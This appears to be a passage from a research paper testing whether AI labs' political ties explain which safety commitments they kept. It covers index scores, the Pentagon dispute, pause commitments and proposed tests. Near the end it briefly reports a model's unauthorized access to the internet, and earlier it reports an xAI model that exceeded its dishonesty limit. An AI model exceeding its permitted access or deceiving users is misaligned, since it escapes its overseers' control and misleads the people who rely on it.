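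The previous section compared the labs on seven commitments, which makes false findings more likely. If each commitment had a single best performer, picked at random, Anthropic would lead on at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. The labs also influence each other. If one weakens a commitment and three rivals follow, the four changes are closer to one event than to four independent ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI, warns that six cases can reveal a pattern but not its cause.

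### Promises that depend on enforcement

Well-connected labs should be quicker to break promises that an agency could punish them for breaking. This can hardly be tested yet, because no state or federal law made a lab follow its own framework until SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The disputed releases of GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think came a month later, but California enforces SB 53, not the federal government. The FTC has not yet decided whether to bring a case.

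xAI's clearest breach is a poor fit. It released a model that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty in the late summer of 2025, when Musk had fallen out with Trump and could not count on leniency. The pause commitments also count against the prediction. No authority ever enforced them, so lenient enforcement can't explain why OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta loosened theirs.

### Scores before and after Trump's return

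If connections made labs careless, the connected labs' compliance should have worsened after January 2025. Wang and colleagues scored the labs on evidence up to the end of 2024, three weeks before the inauguration. The Future of Life Institute has since published three sets of grades, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

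| Lab | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Index, summer 2025 | Index, winter 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google | 76.7% | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Converting the percentages to the index's scale and subtracting may be misleading. On that calculation, OpenAI's 83.3% becomes 3.58, and its score appears to fall by 1.30 by summer 2026. Google's appears to fall by 1.29, Meta's by 1.55, and Anthropic's by only 0.78. These differences would seem to strongly support the idea that political connections make labs careless.

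The support disappears if the same calculation ends in summer 2025. OpenAI's apparent fall is then 1.48 and Anthropic's is 0.80, so the whole decline predates Anthropic dropping its pause commitment and OpenAI signing its classified deal. Most of the decline probably comes from switching measures. Wang and colleagues gave a point for each item a company had documented, while the institute's reviewers graded how good the practices were. A lab that documented a mediocre practice would get full marks on the first measure and a C on the second.

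Comparing editions of the index is safer. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores barely changed, despite the companies' opposite relations with the administration. The scores of Meta and xAI, which both have ties to Trump, changed in opposite directions. Even this comparison is rough, because the summer 2026 edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use. The scores also don't measure whether commitments survived, since Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- during the period when it dropped the pause commitment.

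The index score also partly reflects political strategy, since one indicator covers how a company engages with safety regulation. If all domains and indicators counted equally, moving from the worst grade to the best on that indicator would add about 0.07 to a lab's score, less than a fifth of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

The ranking of the four labs with complete scores has hardly changed. OpenAI and Anthropic swapped the top two places, but only one point out of 30 separated them at the end of 2024. The ranking therefore mostly predates Trump's second term, so the labs' relations with his administration can't have produced it. Politics could still have affected all four labs at once, because the ranking would stay the same if they all got worse together.

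### Promises that the government dislikes

Of the four labs that faced the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", only Anthropic, which had the worst political connections, refused. This is the opposite of what we would expect if connections helped a lab keep a use limit. By mid-February 2026, before Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). An official claimed that one of the three had already accepted the Pentagon's full terms and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

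Of the possible outcomes, this one would count most clearly against the prediction. It looks more like the bargain in Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which a firm on good terms with politicians gives them what they want. But if exactly one of the four labs was going to refuse, there was a one-in-four probability that it would be Anthropic by chance alone.

Anthropic may also have thought that the Pentagon could not easily replace it, and a lab that believes this can refuse the Pentagon whatever its politics. At the time, Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work. A defense official quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* said of the company, "we need them and we need them now". Fortune (2026) pointed out that xAI's new deal for classified systems was already reducing that advantage.

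Anthropic faced serious consequences for its refusal, but it had not refused to take part in war, and the limits it defended allow a lot of military work. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Amodei could not say how the military had used Claude when reporters asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He maintained that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

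Another part of the prediction is that a well-connected lab would suffer less for refusing, which is untested because no such lab has refused. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy argues that the punishment was political. She cites a senior defense official who said, more than a week before the deadline, that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price". But the official was angry about the contract dispute, so the remark doesn't show that a better-connected lab would have escaped punishment.

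Duffy doubts that OpenAI's limits are any safer. If the Pentagon breaks the contract, OpenAI's only remedy is to end it, and Anthropic had also assumed it could walk away. On this view, a use limit lasts as long as officials tolerate it, and OpenAI's limits have not yet been tested.

Punishing one lab may also discourage others from making promises. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*, Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management, warns that companies may hesitate to develop guardrails that could exclude them from government work. If she is right, a comparison of broken promises will miss some of the effect of politics, because it leaves out the promises that labs were afraid to make.

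### Dependence on government contracts

Google is a clear counterexample to the idea that use limits disappear first at labs that get a large share of their revenue from the government. Google's and Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreements each had a $200 million ceiling, which was about 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue and a far smaller share of Google's. Yet Google dropped its ban on weapons work and later accepted lawful-use terms, while Anthropic refused those terms.

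But these ceilings are a poor measure of how much the labs depend on the government. Google also sells cloud services to agencies and military contractors, and the labs don't publish how much of their revenue comes from the government, either directly or through these contractors. Anthropic had far more at risk than its contract.

xAI seems to fit the prediction, since it accepted the Pentagon's terms early and belongs to a rocket company with large government contracts. But it apparently had no comparable limit to give up. A proper test needs a lab that has a use limit, depends heavily on government money and faces a demand to remove the limit. None of the five clearly meets all three conditions.

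### Competition and the political climate

If competition explains which commitments survived, every lab's promises should erode. Of the four predictions, this one has the best support for pause commitments. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI have funded opposing political networks, but both companies weakened their commitments, as did Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. Their argument did not depend on Trump's administration, since they made it four months before his election.

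A week before Anthropic's rewrite, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted struggling to balance safety with commercial pressure. Williams and Freund also think the competitive problem is real.

But all the labs faced the same political climate. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy, it gave three reasons why the old one no longer worked. Tests could not clearly establish whether a model was dangerous, the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". The company had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would help it persuade governments to act, and a pause would achieve less if Washington wasn't going to respond.

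This explanation is political, but it doesn't depend on who donated to whom. Comparing the labs can't separate its effect from that of competition, because all of them faced both. The timing can't separate them either, because OpenAI and Google released new models in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic dropped its commitment and fought with the Pentagon.

Competition also doesn't explain everything the labs did. Anthropic kept its two military limits after three rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. Competition therefore doesn't weaken every promise, or at least doesn't weaken them all at the same speed.

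### Two events on one day

According to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline on February 24, 2026. Anthropic published the policy without its pause commitment the same day, and many readers suspected a connection.

Engadget came closest to asserting that pressure from the Pentagon led Anthropic to change its safety commitments. Its headline placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign", and the article called the two stories, taken together, arguably chilling. But its only evidence was the timing, and it acknowledged that neither Anthropic's announcement nor its interview with TIME mentioned the Pentagon.

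Other coverage was more cautious or denied a link. CP24 (2026), which carried a CNN report, said it was not clear that the change was related to the meeting. In another version of that report, Duffy and Eadicicco cited an unnamed source who called the two matters "separate and unrelated". SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* reported that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN the change was about Anthropic's confidence in its product rather than military pressure. These statements don't settle the question, because the unnamed source may have been speaking for the company and Horowitz was an outsider.

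The order of events shows that the ultimatum did not cause the rewrite. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, five months before Anthropic signed its Pentagon agreement. The company also published its first full risk report and a list of safety goals with the new policy, and it could not have produced all three in response to a meeting that day.

The wider dispute could still have influenced the final text or the publication date. It was public by mid-January, when Albergotti (2026) reported in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* that Hegseth's complaint about models that "won't allow you to fight wars" referred to Anthropic. But the dispute was in the news for six weeks, so a policy published on almost any day in that period would have seemed connected to it.

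Dropping the pause commitment would also have been an odd concession to Hegseth. The commitment had no bearing on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and two days later Anthropic publicly refused the concession he had actually demanded.

### Do promises shape a lab's politics?

Keeping a commitment could also damage a lab's political connections. Anthropic's military limits were in place by 2024, before Hegseth became hostile, and keeping them is one reason its relations with the Pentagon are so bad. It is therefore almost circular to observe that the lab with the worst connections kept its use limits.

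A burdensome promise also gives a lab a reason to support regulation. If Anthropic must maintain a safeguard, it is better off when the law requires the same of its rivals. Anthropic planned for this from the beginning, intending to use its danger thresholds as occasions to ask other companies and governments to act. Its support for regulation then put it at odds with an administration that wanted fewer rules.

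Events after the rewrite don't show whether the pause commitment shaped Anthropic's politics or its politics shaped the commitment. After dropping the commitment, the company gave more money to Public First Action and called for stricter laws. If the commitment had been driving its politics, its support for regulation might have faded. But Williams and Freund had argued that a lab that believes pauses only work collectively should campaign harder for laws, so dropping the commitment could also have led to more political spending.

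The founders' views may explain both the commitments and the political strategy. People who left OpenAI because they feared AI's dangers would probably restrict their own models and support laws that restrict everyone's. The commitments and the strategy would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

### Laws, employees and incidents

All five labs had published a safety framework before California's SB 53 began requiring one, so the law might explain why none has withdrawn its framework, but not why they first published them. Publishing a framework is also an easy promise to keep. Anthropic says its framework and similar ones helped inform the state laws, which suggests that legislators tend to require what labs already do. Legal backing may therefore partly reflect how easy a promise was to keep.

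Employees probably influence which commitments survive, but not consistently. Axios reported unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon. Semafor reported that OpenAI had found a way to satisfy both the Pentagon and its staff, many of whom were skeptical of military uses. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signed, so staff doubts don't determine the outcome. Google employees won a ban on weapons work in 2018 but could not preserve it in 2025.

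Safety incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026, the second of which followed a model's unauthorized access to the internet. Incidents don't explain why labs weakened their promises, because an incident should make a lab more careful. Most of the serious incidents also became public after the pause commitments had weakened. Anthropic's delay in November is harder to classify, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it, but the company had disclosed several in the preceding months.

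### What a better test would need

The easiest improvement would be to score the companies again with Wang and colleagues' method. They published their scores, reasons and search scripts, so other researchers could apply the same 30 questions to documents from 2026 and subtract the old scores from the new ones. The 16 companies can be divided into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, so luck would be much easier to rule out. But many of the 16 don't train frontier models, xAI is not among them, and the method measures what companies disclose rather than everything they do.

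A second frontier lab in open conflict with the government would help test this explanation more than several friendly ones would. With only one such lab, it would take 20 labs in total to reduce the odds of a perfect pattern arising by chance to 1 in 20. With two, seven labs would be enough, because there are 21 ways to choose two out of seven.

The new Democratic majority in Congress allows a test closer to the one Goldman and colleagues based on the 1994 election. Researchers could record each lab's promises and party ties before the new committee chairs take over in January 2027, then check whether labs with Republican ties become more careful and labs with Democratic ties less so. Because the presidency will not change parties, this would test the value of allies in Congress, not of access to the president.

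Testing the predictions about use limits would require the full Pentagon contracts and figures for each lab's revenue from the government and government contractors. Dated drafts of Anthropic's policy would show whether the company had decided to drop the pause commitment before its dispute with the Pentagon began.
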